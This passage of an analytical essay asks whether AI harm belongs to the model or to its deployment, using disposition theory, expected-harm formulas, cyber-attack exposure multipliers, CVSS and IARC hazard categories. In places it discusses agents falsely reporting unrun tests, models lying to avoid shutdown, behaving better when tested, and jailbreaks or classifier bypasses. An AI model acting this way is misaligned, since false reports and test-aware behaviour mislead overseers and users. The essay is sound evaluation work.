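Chance also matters, since a model may fail in a context on one try and not on the next. Barbara Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, shows that such chance is a problem for the proportion account. She imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however someone drops it. On the standard reading, "it would break" means that it breaks in all of the closest possible versions of the case. In every case, the object survives in some of those versions, so "it would break" is never true of it, and the account would not count an object that almost always breaks as fragile. Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* raises a related objection to the simple analysis, that a thing can have a disposition and still might not show it when triggered.

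Manley and Wasserman consider replacing "would" with "would probably", but acknowledge that this can't settle how fragile something is, because a near-certain break should count for more than a likely one. Vetter describes each case in enough detail to include the outcome of the chance event, then counts the cases.

Suppose three models are each tested in the same 100 contexts, and in every context the first gives a harmful answer 51% of the time, the second 99% and the third 49%. If we count the contexts in which each model is more likely than not to give a harmful answer, the scores are 100%, 100% and 0%. Vetter's version in effect counts individual answers, which gives scores of 51%, 99% and 49%. Averaging f(m, c) over the contexts with equal weights also gives these second figures.

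Equal weights are a choice, however, and the proportion account provides no method for choosing weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "extremely difficult" to make sense of proportions here. There are infinitely many cases, and how much each one counts is supposed to depend on several things, including how close it is to actual circumstances, so a "larger share" of them has no obvious meaning. Prompts raise the same problem. Medical and legal questions can each be asked in endlessly many ways, so we can't determine by counting possible prompts whether medical questions should make up a tenth of the total or half.

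The weights given to different kinds of questions can decide which model looks better, even when neither model changes. Suppose model A fails on 10% of medical questions and 1% of legal ones, while model B fails on 2% and 5%. With equal weights, A fails 5.5% of the time and B 3.5%. If 90% of the questions are legal, A fails 1.9% of the time and B 4.7%. The order switches when medical questions make up a third of the mix.

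So the analyst tries to remove q(c) but ends up using it again to weight the cases. Applying the same reference mix of cases to every model removes the differences between deployments, but someone still has to choose the mix.

### Dispositions that depend on surroundings

Some philosophers reject the duplicates principle. In her doctoral thesis, *The metaphysics of dispositions* (1999), Jennifer McKitrick argues that certain dispositions, such as vulnerability, are extrinsic. A vulnerable thing is susceptible to harm even if nothing is harming it now, so vulnerability looks like a disposition. But if someone builds a fortress around the thing, it stops being vulnerable even though the thing itself hasn't changed. McKitrick developed the case in a 2003 paper, where she counts a disposition as extrinsic if a thing can have it while a perfect duplicate lacks it.

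Lewis's paper answers examples like this with the case of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother who is neither. Lewis says that the disposition protecting Willie is his brother's, because its cause lies in the brother. A defender of Lewis could likewise say that, in the fortress example, the power to resist attack belongs to the walls, since the town inside would burn as easily as ever if attackers got past them. Park's *Against extrinsic dispositions* instead contests McKitrick's definition. It proposes that a thing has a disposition if, under a certain condition, it would interact with another thing in a certain manner, and defends this definition partly by arguing that it is simpler.

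Part of the disagreement seems to be about words. In ordinary speech, whether something is "vulnerable" depends on its surroundings, while whether it is "fragile" mostly doesn't. People who assess AI use both kinds of term. "Safe to release" is like "vulnerable", since a model can become safe to release when its developer adds identity checks, while "tends to lie about its work" is like "fragile". On McKitrick's view, we could call both dispositions, and an analyst can measure both. But if another company obtains the weights and runs them without the identity checks, only the tendency to lie carries over. Anyone comparing models across deployments needs the kind of disposition that identical copies share, even if McKitrick is right that other kinds exist.

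### Where the model ends

Under the duplicates principle, a thing's dispositions depend on what is inside it, but the principle doesn't specify what counts as the thing. Lewis gives the example of a person who sees yellow when looking at a certain disc. We can say that the disc is disposed to affect the person, that the person is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the two together are disposed to produce the sensation. Similarly, a set of weights, an assistant with standing instructions and a finished product can each have their own dispositions.

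The table uses invented figures for one request, in which a user plainly asks for malware. Starting with the third row, each row adds something to the one before it.

| What counts as "the model" | Failure rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before refusal training | 80% | Mostly what the model is able to do |
| Weights after refusal training | 5% | How the released weights respond to a bare request |
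| Adding a system prompt that limits the assistant to cooking | 1% | The assistant under one company's instructions |
| Adding software that asks again after a refusal, up to ten tries in all | About 10% | The agent as a working system |
| Adding a classifier that blocks 90% of harmful outputs | About 1% | The product that the user meets |

The rise to 10% assumes the tries are independent, so the chance of at least one failure in ten tries is 1 − 0.99^10. The cooking assistant and the finished product have nearly the same rate, but the product's rate depends on the classifier. If an attacker bypasses the classifier, the rate returns to about 10%.

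Refusal training is the most disputed step. It changes the weights, so every copy has its effects, and by the duplicates principle those effects belong to the model. Clymer and colleagues nevertheless count refusal training as a safeguard in their safety case. Lewis's analysis is compatible with both views because it allows one thing to have opposite dispositions. A glass might have a structure that makes it break when struck and another built-in property that would remove this structure before the break. Similarly, a refusing model is disposed to refuse but keeps whatever enables it to write malware, which is why jailbreaks work. The comparison isn't exact, because a refusal leaves the underlying ability in place. This makes it more like a built-in mask than a built-in fink like the one in the glass.

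Choi denies that a glass with such built-in protection is fragile, but several philosophers have disputed this. *Unfinkable dispositions* defines ideal conditions as ones without any external finks or antidotes (another word for masks), under the actual laws of nature. A tester who used this definition would switch off the classifiers and leave the trained refusals alone. This suits a score of how the model tends to behave, whereas the 80% in the first row is closer to a capability.

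The system prompt is part of the context c in the formula because it isn't in the weights, and another company can run the same weights under a different prompt. But if a developer always offers the model with a certain prompt, it is reasonable to test the two together, as long as nobody applies the result to the weights alone.

Scaffolding is software that lets a model carry out a long task by calling it repeatedly, running the tools it selects and returning the results. Scaffolding can raise a failure rate without changing the weights, as the retry software does in the table. It can also supply part of the trigger, as the automated replies did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra. So two laboratories that test the same weights with different scaffolding are measuring different agents.

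Whether external classifiers count as part of the model affects how many models there are. Anthropic describes two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as one model. The products have a single set of dispositions if the classifiers are excluded, but may have two if the classifiers are included.

In the formula, the model's own disposition includes the effects of refusal training but nothing added afterward, because those effects stay the same when a model moves between deployments. A hospital choosing between finished products would do better to look at the last row of the table. Either boundary is valid, but readers can learn little from a published rate without knowing which one it uses.

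### Is safety a property of the model?

The best-known argument against judging models in isolation comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, a safety question is meaningful only if it specifies a context. Their main reason is that a model often lacks the information to tell a harmful use from a harmless one.

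Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. A phishing email may say that a deadline is close and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious content is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write such emails for anyone, including marketers. The same holds for disinformation, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content had about 50 times the impact of false content. On biological weapons, they argue that most of the questions an attacker would need to ask are about synthetic biology in general.

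If a marketer and a criminal send the model the same words, the context c is the same, so f(m, c) is the same for both and only the severity differs. Suppose a product receives a million such requests and writes every email, one sender in 1,000 is a criminal, and each criminal's email does $500 of damage. The expected harm is $500,000. If the share of criminals rises to one in 100, the expected harm rises to $5 million, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Training the model to refuse half of these requests at random would halve the harm, but with one criminal in 1,000 it would also turn away 499,500 honest customers.

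The phishing email also resembles the styrofoam dish, since somebody else completes the damage. Whether the model still has a harmful disposition depends on how broadly we define one. Lewis contrasts fragility, which seems to require that a thing break in a direct and standard way, with the lethality of HIV. We call the virus lethal even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections. An expected-harm score uses this broader sense and counts damage however it comes about. Someone asking how aligned a model is usually means the narrower kind of disposition, like fragility.

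Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and several other failures. They also grant exceptions within misuse. A model can refuse to produce sexual images of children or memorised copyrighted text without knowing the user's purpose, because these outputs are harmful however they are used. Even for phishing, the argument holds only if the attacker hides the purpose of the task from the model. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends both has seen all the evidence of the attack, although a careful attacker could divide the work among separate sessions.

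Safety depends on the setting, but that doesn't mean the model has no dispositions to measure. Whether a glass survives the week depends on who is in the house, but some glasses are still more fragile than others. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However intelligent the model inside is, the worst this product can do is give the wrong label. The restriction makes the product safe, but we can't infer from it what the same weights would do with access to an email account.

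Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that developers should make some safety interventions in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that ruling out either in general is unhelpful. This advice is sensible and compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since they say that aligning models is not useless. But the best place to intervene isn't always where the problem comes from. A company can cover up a model's bad tendency with a filter, and it can train the model to refuse more in order to reduce a danger that comes entirely from its users.

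### What incident records can show

Evidence from actual harms also points to deployment as a source of harm. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mia Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports. She identified six ways harm comes about and checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents. The three intentional ones are systems built to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", an unintended result of deploying a system in a particular setting.

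AI failures, such as errors and bias, bear most directly on f. Oversight failures belong with b, and integration harm belongs with the choice of setting. Misuse involves both the model and its users, because a user has to make the request and the system has to comply. In one of Hoffmann's examples, antisemitic groups labelled pictures of wheeled ovens as baby strollers for Jews. Google's image search then ranked those pictures first for that phrase by matching words to nearby images, as it did for everybody.

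Hoffmann concludes that efforts aimed only at models could neglect oversight failures and integration harm in particular. The cases support this, since a more accurate model doesn't help much if the person checking its work has stopped reading it. Her claim that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capabilities is harder to establish from incidents. Many of the cases involve simple, single-purpose systems, but the database doesn't record how much people use each kind of system. If simple systems caused 60 incidents in 60 billion uses and advanced models caused 40 in 4 billion, the advanced models would have fewer incidents but ten times as many per use. Hoffmann also warns that the database reflects what journalists choose to cover, so it probably underrepresents less spectacular harms. Even if harm is only weakly linked to capability, it may still depend on disposition,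 because a very capable model may rarely misbehave.

### Tendencies that travel with the weights

The case that a disposition is the model's own is strongest where the model doesn't need to know anything about the user. A coding agent that reports passing tests it never ran has a record of what it ran, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from missing information doesn't apply. If the same weights also invent a source for a lawyer and tell a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't, the three cases have the weights in common, while the users, tools and instructions differ. If other models reported honestly in the same three settings, it would be hard to attribute the false reports to the settings.

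Consistent behavior across settings is evidence that a disposition is the model's own, but it isn't required. A glass that is always kept in packing material never breaks, but it is still fragile. Similarly, a model can have a disposition that shows only in rare circumstances, such as lying when an honest report would get it shut down. That disposition is as much a property of the weights as a general tendency to lie, and differs only in what triggers it.

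The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates loose names for dispositions from exact ones. "Fragile" is a loose name that may cover several exact dispositions, such as breaking when struck, when twisted or when shaken. "Deceptive" probably covers more. A model might hide its own mistakes from users but never deceive anyone on a user's behalf, or the reverse, so an evaluator who finds one of these dispositions can't assume the others. The results for GPT-6 Astra are a reason for caution, because it looked worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in the Institute's simulation and better in Socket's. Statistical analysis is needed to tell whether several exact dispositions reflect one underlying trait.

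Some models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The weights don't change during the test, so the model keeps its disposition, although it looks finkish because the bad behaviour disappears whenever someone checks for it. The test is a different context from the deployment it was meant to imitate, and f can be low in one and high in the other. An evaluator who averaged over recognisable tests would therefore report a lower failure rate than the same weights would have in deployment.

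## When exposure can be factored out as a multiplier

The simplest way to separate a model from its setting is to treat expected harm as the product of two numbers, one for the model and one for the deployment:

H(m, D) = a(m) × E(D)

Here a(m) measures how badly model m tends to behave, and E(D) measures how much harm results from a given amount of bad behaviour in deployment D. When this equation holds, an analyst can divide a product's score by E(D) to get a figure for the model that applies to every other product built on it. A company can also measure E(D) once for its health app and use that value to forecast the harm from each new model it considers. The equation holds only when the models' failure rates meet a strict condition.

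### Proportional failure rates

Suppose that every model's failure rate in a context is a number for the model multiplied by a number for the context:

f(m, c) = a(m) × k(c)

Some contexts are harder than others, so k(c) varies, but a context that is hard for one model is equally hard, relative to the rest, for all of them. Putting this into the formula for expected harm gives

H(m, D) = V × Σ_c q(c) × a(m) × k(c) × (1 − b(c)) × S(c)

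= a(m) × [V × Σ_c q(c) × k(c) × (1 − b(c)) × S(c)]

Since a(m) is the same in every term, it can be factored out of the sum. The expression left in the square brackets doesn't depend on the model, so it is E(D).

The condition is also necessary if the multiplier has to work for every context mix. Imagine a deployment in which all the contexts are of one kind, c. The sum then has a single term, V × f(m, c) × (1 − b(c)) × S(c). If this equals a(m) × E(D), then f(m, c) must be a(m) times something that doesn't depend on the model, which is the proportionality condition again. (This assumes that safeguards don't stop every failure and that the failures do some damage.)

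The condition means that the ratio of any two models' failure rates is the same for every kind of task. A model that fails twice as often as another on medical questions must also fail twice as often on coding, tax returns and everything else.

f might factor into a(m)k(c) if failures came from something like general carelessness. If each model slips at its own constant rate, and contexts differ only in how often a slip is dangerous, then a(m) is the rate of slips and k(c) is the share that are dangerous. But models also fail because they lack particular knowledge, and developers often train them to fix particular problems. A developer who improves a model's medical answers lowers f in medical contexts and perhaps nowhere else. The old and new versions would then have different failure rates in medicine but nearly equal rates in law.

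Proportionality can also hold for short tasks and fail for long ones, because no failure rate can exceed 100%. The agent described earlier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful action at each step. An agent with a 2 in 1,000 chance is about twice as likely to do harm at least once over ten steps, but only about 1.4 times as likely over a thousand (86% against 63%). Its expected number of harmful actions is still double, at two per thousand steps instead of one. So an analyst can use a multiplier here when counting harmful actions, but not when counting tasks with at least one harmful action.

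This assumes that safeguards and severity don't depend on the model. If a filter catches one model's clumsy malware more easily than another's, b depends on the model too. In that case, the whole product f × (1 − b) × S has to be proportional across contexts, not just the failure rates.

### When failure rates cross

Suppose model A fails 4 times per 10,000 medical contexts and once per 10,000 coding contexts, while model B fails once per 10,000 medical contexts and 3 times per 10,000 coding contexts. The table shows failures per 10,000 contexts for these models and two more invented ones. Model X fails exactly twice as often as B in both kinds of context, and model Y fails less often than either A or B in both.

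| Model | Medical only | Coding only | 80% medical | 40% medical | 20% medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| X | 2 | 6 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Whether A or B has the higher rate depends on the context mix, as in the earlier example of medical and legal questions. A's rate is more than twice B's when 80% of contexts are medical, but B's is higher when only 20% are. The rates are equal when the medical share p satisfies 4p + (1 − p) = p + 3(1 − p), which gives p = 0.4. Saying that B is safer than A therefore assumes that more than 40% of the product's contexts are medical.

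The multiplier works for Model X. Its rate is twice Model B's in every column, so it is twice as bad as B whatever the product is for.

Model Y meets a weaker condition. Its rate is lower than A's and B's in both kinds of context, so its total is lower under any mix. An analyst can therefore rank Y as safest without knowing anything about the deployment, but can't say how much safer it is without knowing the mix. A's rate is about six times Y's when 80% of contexts are medical, but only about twice Y's when 20% are.

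More generally, the ratio between two models' expected harms always lies between the smallest and largest ratios of their failure rates in single contexts. This follows from rewriting it as a weighted average:

H(A, D) / H(B, D) = Σ_c w(c) × f(A, c) / f(B, c)

where w(c) is the share of B's expected harm that comes from context c. A fails four times as often as B in medical contexts and a third as often in coding contexts, so in any product that combines the two, A does somewhere between a third of B's harm and four times as much. This gives an analyst something to do when proportionality holds only roughly. If the ratios across contexts run from 1.8 to 2.3, "about twice as harmful" is a fair description for any deployment. If they run from a third to four, one number for the model won't do.

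In the same weighted average, severity and safeguards can change the models' order, just as the context mix can. If a medical failure does ten times as much damage as a coding failure, A and B tie when about 6% of contexts are medical, instead of 40%. If severity is equal but a safeguard catches three-quarters of medical failures and no coding failures, they tie at about 73%. Volume can't change the order because it multiplies every term equally, and the same is true of a safeguard that stops the same share of failures in every context.

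Testers also need a lot of data to know whether two models' expected-harm scores cross. If model A fails four times in 10,000 medical contexts, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 failures per 10,000. One failure from model B in the same number of contexts is compatible with rates from nearly zero to more than 5 per 10,000. A test of this size can't establish that A fails more often than B in medical contexts, let alone locate the tie at 40%.

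The UK AI Security Institute's and Socket's simulations ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders, which may be a real case of crossing. The testers counted different things, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but opposite orders would be unlikely if the ratio between the two models were fixed.

### An exposure multiplier for cyber attacks

Anterola and colleagues use a multiplier of this kind in their model of AI-assisted cyber attacks. They take the harm a model would cause if the public could use it through an API (an online connection for sending requests to the model), then multiply it by an "exposure scalar" for the release condition. The scalar is 1 for public API access, less than 1 when the developer restricts access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. They call the single scalar a simplifying assumption, and in their detailed calculation they use a separate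 one for each tier of attacker.

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues divide this among ten kinds of attack and five attacker tiers, from AT1 (low-skill attackers who make many attempts) to AT5 (attackers with nation-state resources). For each kind of attack, they choose values for how many extra attempts a model would lead to, how many of those would succeed, and how much damage each success would do.

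For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year. If a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview adds 10%, or 5,000 attempts, and 60% of these succeed at $4 million each, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The 60% comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six out of ten runs.

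Harm from all ten kinds of attack totals $67.9 billion a year with public access. The table's second column lists Anterola and colleagues' totals for each release condition. The other two columns show the harm under each condition divided by the harm under public access, first for a model at the level of Mythos Preview and then for a weaker model that adds nothing in tier AT3, which covers ransomware and data theft at large companies.

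| Release condition | Yearly harm, Mythos Preview level | Multiplier, Mythos Preview level | Multiplier, no AT3 contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Public API | $67.9 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion | 0.0047 | 0.0031 |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Near 0 | Near 0 |

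In this calculation, changing the release condition while holding capability fixed raises the total from under $10 million to more than $135 billion. If access stays public, differences in the capability that the network test measures have a much smaller effect. A model that fails every run, and so contributes nothing in AT3, would still add $49.9 billion a year.

### Why the multiplier depends on the model

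Anterola and colleagues break the scalar for a release condition and attacker tier into five parts:

s = A × C × T × D + L

In this equation, A is actor access, or how much access attackers of that tier can get to the model. C is capability retention, the share of the model's capability they can still use. T is throughput, or how much they can do with it, and D is detection failure, the chance that monitoring misses them. L is leakage, which covers routes such as theft of the weights. Because leakage is added instead of multiplied, some exposure remains even if the developer reduces access to zero.

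Access varies greatly between tiers. When a developer checks its users' identities, low-skill attackers will rarely pass the checks, so Anterola and colleagues set A at 0.01 for AT1. They set it near 1 for AT5, because a government can pose as a legitimate customer. The scalars for vetted access therefore range from 0.001 to 0.09. Applying them to the harm in each tier gives the total for vetted access:

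| Attacker tier and typical attacks | Harm with public access | Scalar for vetted access | Harm with vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: phishing, common malware | $26.4 billion | 0.001 | $26 million |
| AT2: email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $23.25 billion | 0.005 | $116 million |
| AT3: ransomware and data theft at large companies | $18 billion | 0.009 | $162 million |
| AT4: unknown flaws, software supply chains | $0.24 billion | 0.045 | $11 million |
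| AT5: critical infrastructure, whole countries | $0.01 billion | 0.09 | $1 million |
| Total | $67.9 billion | 0.0047 | $316 million |

The overall multiplier of 0.0047 is the harm with vetted access, $316 million, divided by the harm with public access, $67.9 billion. It is an average of the five scalars, weighted by how much harm the model adds in each tier. Without the AT3 contribution, the two amounts fall to $154 million and $49.9 billion, and the multiplier falls to 0.0031. The multiplier for GPT-5.5, which completed the network attack in two of ten runs, is between these values, at about 0.0037.

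So no single multiplier for vetted access fits every model. An analyst who calculated a multiplier of 0.0031 from a weaker model and applied it to one at the level of Mythos Preview would predict about $210 million a year, a third less than the full calculation gives. The error could be much larger for models with more unusual abilities. Suppose one model adds $60 billion of harm with public access, all through AT1 phishing, and another adds $10 billion, all through AT4 attacks on software supply chains. Restricting both to vetted users reduces the harm to $60 million for the phishing model and $450 million for the supply-chain model. The phishing model therefore adds six times as much harm as the supply-chain model with public access, but less than a seventh as much with vetted access.

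The multiplier for safety filters barely changes, from 0.58 to 0.59, because Anterola and colleagues give the filters similar scalars across tiers. The multiplier for open weights doesn't change, because they use 2 in every tier. An exposure multiplier is therefore more trustworthy for measures that affect all attackers about equally than for measures such as identity checks, which exclude some of them.

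Better defences can also change the multiplier. Anterola and colleagues first assume that defenders gain nothing from AI, then test what happens if AI-assisted defence removes some of the harm in AT1 and AT2, where they think defensive tools are most mature. If it removes 75%, the total with public access falls from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Although the model and the identity checks stay the same, the vetted multiplier rises to about 0.0068 because a larger share of the remaining harm comes from attackers who are harder to exclude.

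Anterola and colleagues calculate that safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its public-access level to bring the harm below $1 billion a year, and they present the 1.5% as a target for auditors. They take the $1 billion from a Californian law, SB 53, and use it as a rough reference point, since the law applies it to a single incident and not to a yearly total. An auditor who confirmed that a company's identity checks met the target for one model would have to repeat the calculation for the next model.

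### Capability and refusals

The model term in this calculation is a capability. Anterola and colleagues base the AT3 success rate on whether a model can complete an attack when a tester assigns it, and they don't include how often the model would refuse. Two equally capable models would have the same calculated harm before the scalar is applied, even if one refuses almost every request for help with an attack and the other refuses none.

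Anterola and colleagues list refusal behaviour and resistance to jailbreaks, along with identity checks and monitoring, among the things that would have to reduce exposure for vetted access to be acceptable. If trained refusals count as part of the model, the exposure multiplier includes a disposition. The multiplier then depends on the model in a second way, because the reduction in exposure attributed to a release condition comes partly from the refusals of whichever model the developer releases under it.

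The scalar of 2 for open weights also mixes exposure with dispositions. It reflects both wider access to the original model and the behaviour of altered versions, since people can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safety measures.

The calculation can still serve its purpose of translating companies' capability thresholds into expected harm. But its model term doesn't measure how aligned a model is, and dividing the total by the scalar wouldn't produce such a measure.

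The numbers are also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe the scalars as "uncited author priors", meaning their own starting assumptions rather than measurements of any real safeguard. The $500 billion baseline has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every total rises and falls with it. They chose the split between kinds of attack to add up to the baseline. They also have two estimates of the chance that an AT3 attack succeeds, 60% from the network test and 8.4% from multiplying the chances of success at each stage, and they don't resolve the difference. Using 8.4% would lower the vetted multiplier to about 0.0034. They make a strong claim only about public access, where the harm exceeds $1 billion across the whole range for the baseline.

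### Severity scores for software flaws

Computer security has used a similar separation for about two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the non-profit FIRST, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 4.0 (FIRST, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, 2023), the base metrics cover features of a flaw that stay the same over time and across organisations, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over the internet. Threat metrics cover whether anybody is attacking the flaw yet. Environmental metrics cover one organisation's setting, including how well it protects the affected system and how much it depends on that system. The software's maintainer usually supplies the base metrics, and the organisation that runs the software is supposed to add the rest.

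In CVSS, an organisation adjusts a score for its setting by replacing individual base values and recalculating, not by multiplying the base score by an environmental score. Suppose a computer has one flaw that attackers can exploit over the internet and another that they can exploit only at the keyboard. If the organisation moves the computer to an isolated network, it can change the remote flaw's "attack vector" from "Network" to "Adjacent", which lowers that flaw's score. The keyboard flaw keeps its score because isolating the network doesn't stop someone at the keyboard. No single multiplier for "isolated network" could produce both results, just as no single multiplier for vetted access works for both phishing and supply-chain attacks.

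The scores aren't suited to multiplication anyway, because they come from a ranking. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the developers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups and asked experts which groups were more severe. They ranked the groups with the Elo method, which chess federations use to rank players, and then fitted the ranking to the scale from 0 to 10. A flaw with a score of 8 is more severe than one with a score of 4, but not necessarily twice as damaging.

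The CVSS base score also reflects exposure. FIRST rates flaws that attackers can exploit over a network as more severe partly because more people could attack them, and the number of possible attackers depends on the world outside the code. Analysts also score base metrics for a reasonable worst case across the places where the software runs. If a flaw is exploitable only in a particular configuration, they have to assume the system is in that configuration. If an organisation hasn't entered threat or environmental values, the calculation uses the most severe ones. CVSS therefore holds exposure fixed at a severe level rather than removing it.

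Like the base score, a worst-case score for AI models would have the advantage that anyone could compute it without knowing about a particular deployment. But it could mislead a buyer comparing two models if each fails less often than the other in some contexts. In the earlier example, A's worst case is a product used only in medical contexts, where it fails 4 times in 10,000, and B's is a product used only in coding contexts, where it fails 3 times in 10,000. B would get the better score, but a company that chose B for a coding assistant because of that score would have three times as many failures as with A.

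Many organisations treat the base score as if it measured their own risk. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a government catalogue of software flaws, publishes base metrics and leaves the other metrics to its users. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". When a vendor announces a flaw but releases no details, NVD assigns the maximum score of 10, so a very high score can reflect missing information. Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed*, an article from a security company, reports that most organisations concentrate on the base score. More than half of the roughly 25,000 flaws disclosed in 2022 had a base score in the "high" or "critical" range, so the score gives a security team little help in deciding what to fix first.

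FIRST's response includes a naming rule that would be easy to copy. Publishers should label a score CVSS-B if it uses only base metrics, and CVSS-BTE if it also includes threat and environmental metrics. FIRST considers CVSS-BTE scores "much closer" to risk, although even these leave out the number of customers affected and the money lost. A published score for an AI model could carry a similar label showing whether it includes safeguards, a particular mix of users or the amount of use. The label wouldn't make the parts separable, but readers would be less likely to mistake a product's score for a score of the weights inside it.

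### Cancer hazards and cancer risks

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, separates hazard from risk more sharply. Its Monographs review the evidence on whether substances, jobs and other exposures can cause cancer. An earlier preamble to the series, quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *IARC adds to 'risk' vs 'hazard' confusion*, defined a cancer hazard as an agent "capable of causing cancer under some circumstances", and a cancer risk as an estimate of the effects to expect from exposure to a hazard.

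The Monographs identify hazards, and IARC leaves the full, quantified assessment of risk to others. The series' old title obscured this. According to IARC's *Preamble 2019* (2019), the title referred to the "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" until 2019, when it changed to the "identification of carcinogenic hazards". IARC (2024) published an infographic explaining the difference between hazard and risk, with tobacco smoking as the example.

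A hazard finding is a yes-or-no judgment, so there is no number to multiply by exposure. To estimate the risk, an assessor has to know how the chance of cancer changes with the dose and how large a dose people receive. IARC allowed for some estimates of this dose-response relationship in an earlier version of the preamble, but they were not the main purpose of the Monographs.

Dose-response curves can cross, just as models' failure rates can. Suppose one substance causes 1 extra cancer per 100,000 people at a low dose and 50 at a high dose, while another causes 5 at the low dose and 20 at the high dose. The second is worse for the general public, if most people receive low doses, and the first is worse for factory workers who receive high doses. Both substances are hazards at either dose, but which is more dangerous depends on the dose.

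People misread hazard findings as statements about risk. The American Chemistry Council's *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks* complains that IARC's findings led to alarming headlines about shift work and very hot drinks, even though many of the agents IARC lists pose little or no risk. The council represents chemical companies, which have an obvious interest in playing down cancer findings, but it is right that people can't tell from a hazard finding how worried to be.

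The closest equivalent for an AI model would be a finding that it can cause a given harm in some circumstances, such as "This model will write working malware in at least one context." That statement is probably true of most advanced models, because jailbreaks exist for them. Such a finding depends very little on the deployment, but it also barely distinguishes one model from another. A disposition falls between IARC's two categories because it includes how often the model fails in each context but not how often those contexts arise.

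IARC has good reason to publish hazards even when the current risk is very low, because people may find new uses for a substance that change the exposure. IARC holds that a hazard finding should trigger action to protect public health, either directly or through a risk assessment, and that authorities should treat it as one part of the evidence. The same reasoning supports publishing a model's failure rates for each context, including contexts that don't arise in its current products. B's coding failures do no harm in an app that answers only medical questions, but a company that later wants to build a coding assistant on B will need to know about them.

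## Comparing models on a common set of contexts

When one model fails more often on medical questions and another on coding, no single multiplier can convert a score for one product into a score for another. An analyst can still compare the two models by estimating how each would perform in the same contexts. Epidemiologists have worked on a similar problem since the nineteenth century, because a town full of retirees can have more deaths per thousand people than a university town even if its residents are healthier at every age. Their methods, which start from a rate, apply to AI models with little change.

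### Choosing a unit of use

A crude rate is the number of harmful events divided by the amount of use. The division removes the effect of volume, V, but the analyst has to choose the unit of use, and that choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose a research agent causes 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks and a support agent causes 1, but the research agent's tasks take ten hours each and the support agent's take one. The research agent then causes twice as many incidents per task but only a fifth as many per hour (0.2 per 1,000 hours, compared with 1).

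The better unit depends on how the incidents happen. If an agent can do damage at any step, a longer task gives it more chances, so hours or steps are fairer. If most incidents come from misreading the instructions at the start, tasks are fairer. No choice of unit corrects for the two agents doing different work.

Measuring incidents per hour also penalises faster agents. If an agent becomes twice as fast but has the same number of incidents per task, its hourly rate doubles, although its users are no worse off per task. A related problem arises in *VLADriveBench* (2026), which tests whether driving models act in line with their own written reasoning. The test records ten steps a second, so a 10-second wait at a red light contributes 100 steps, while 2 seconds of cruising contribute only 20. If reasoning and action always matched at the light but only half the time on the move, the average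 score per step would be 92%. *VLADriveBench* therefore averages over each metre of road, which in this example would give a score not much above 50%.

A comparison on harmful requests can score one answer per request or many. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 63.9%.

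### Standardised rates

To compare the two towns, an epidemiologist takes the death rate at each age in each town and works out how many people would die if both towns had the same age structure. For AI models, the kinds of context take the place of age groups. The analyst chooses a reference mix, q_ref(c), and calculates the standardised rate

R*(m) = Σ_c q_ref(c) × f(m, c)

This is called direct standardisation. The sum can also include severity and safeguards, but the method is easier to understand without them.

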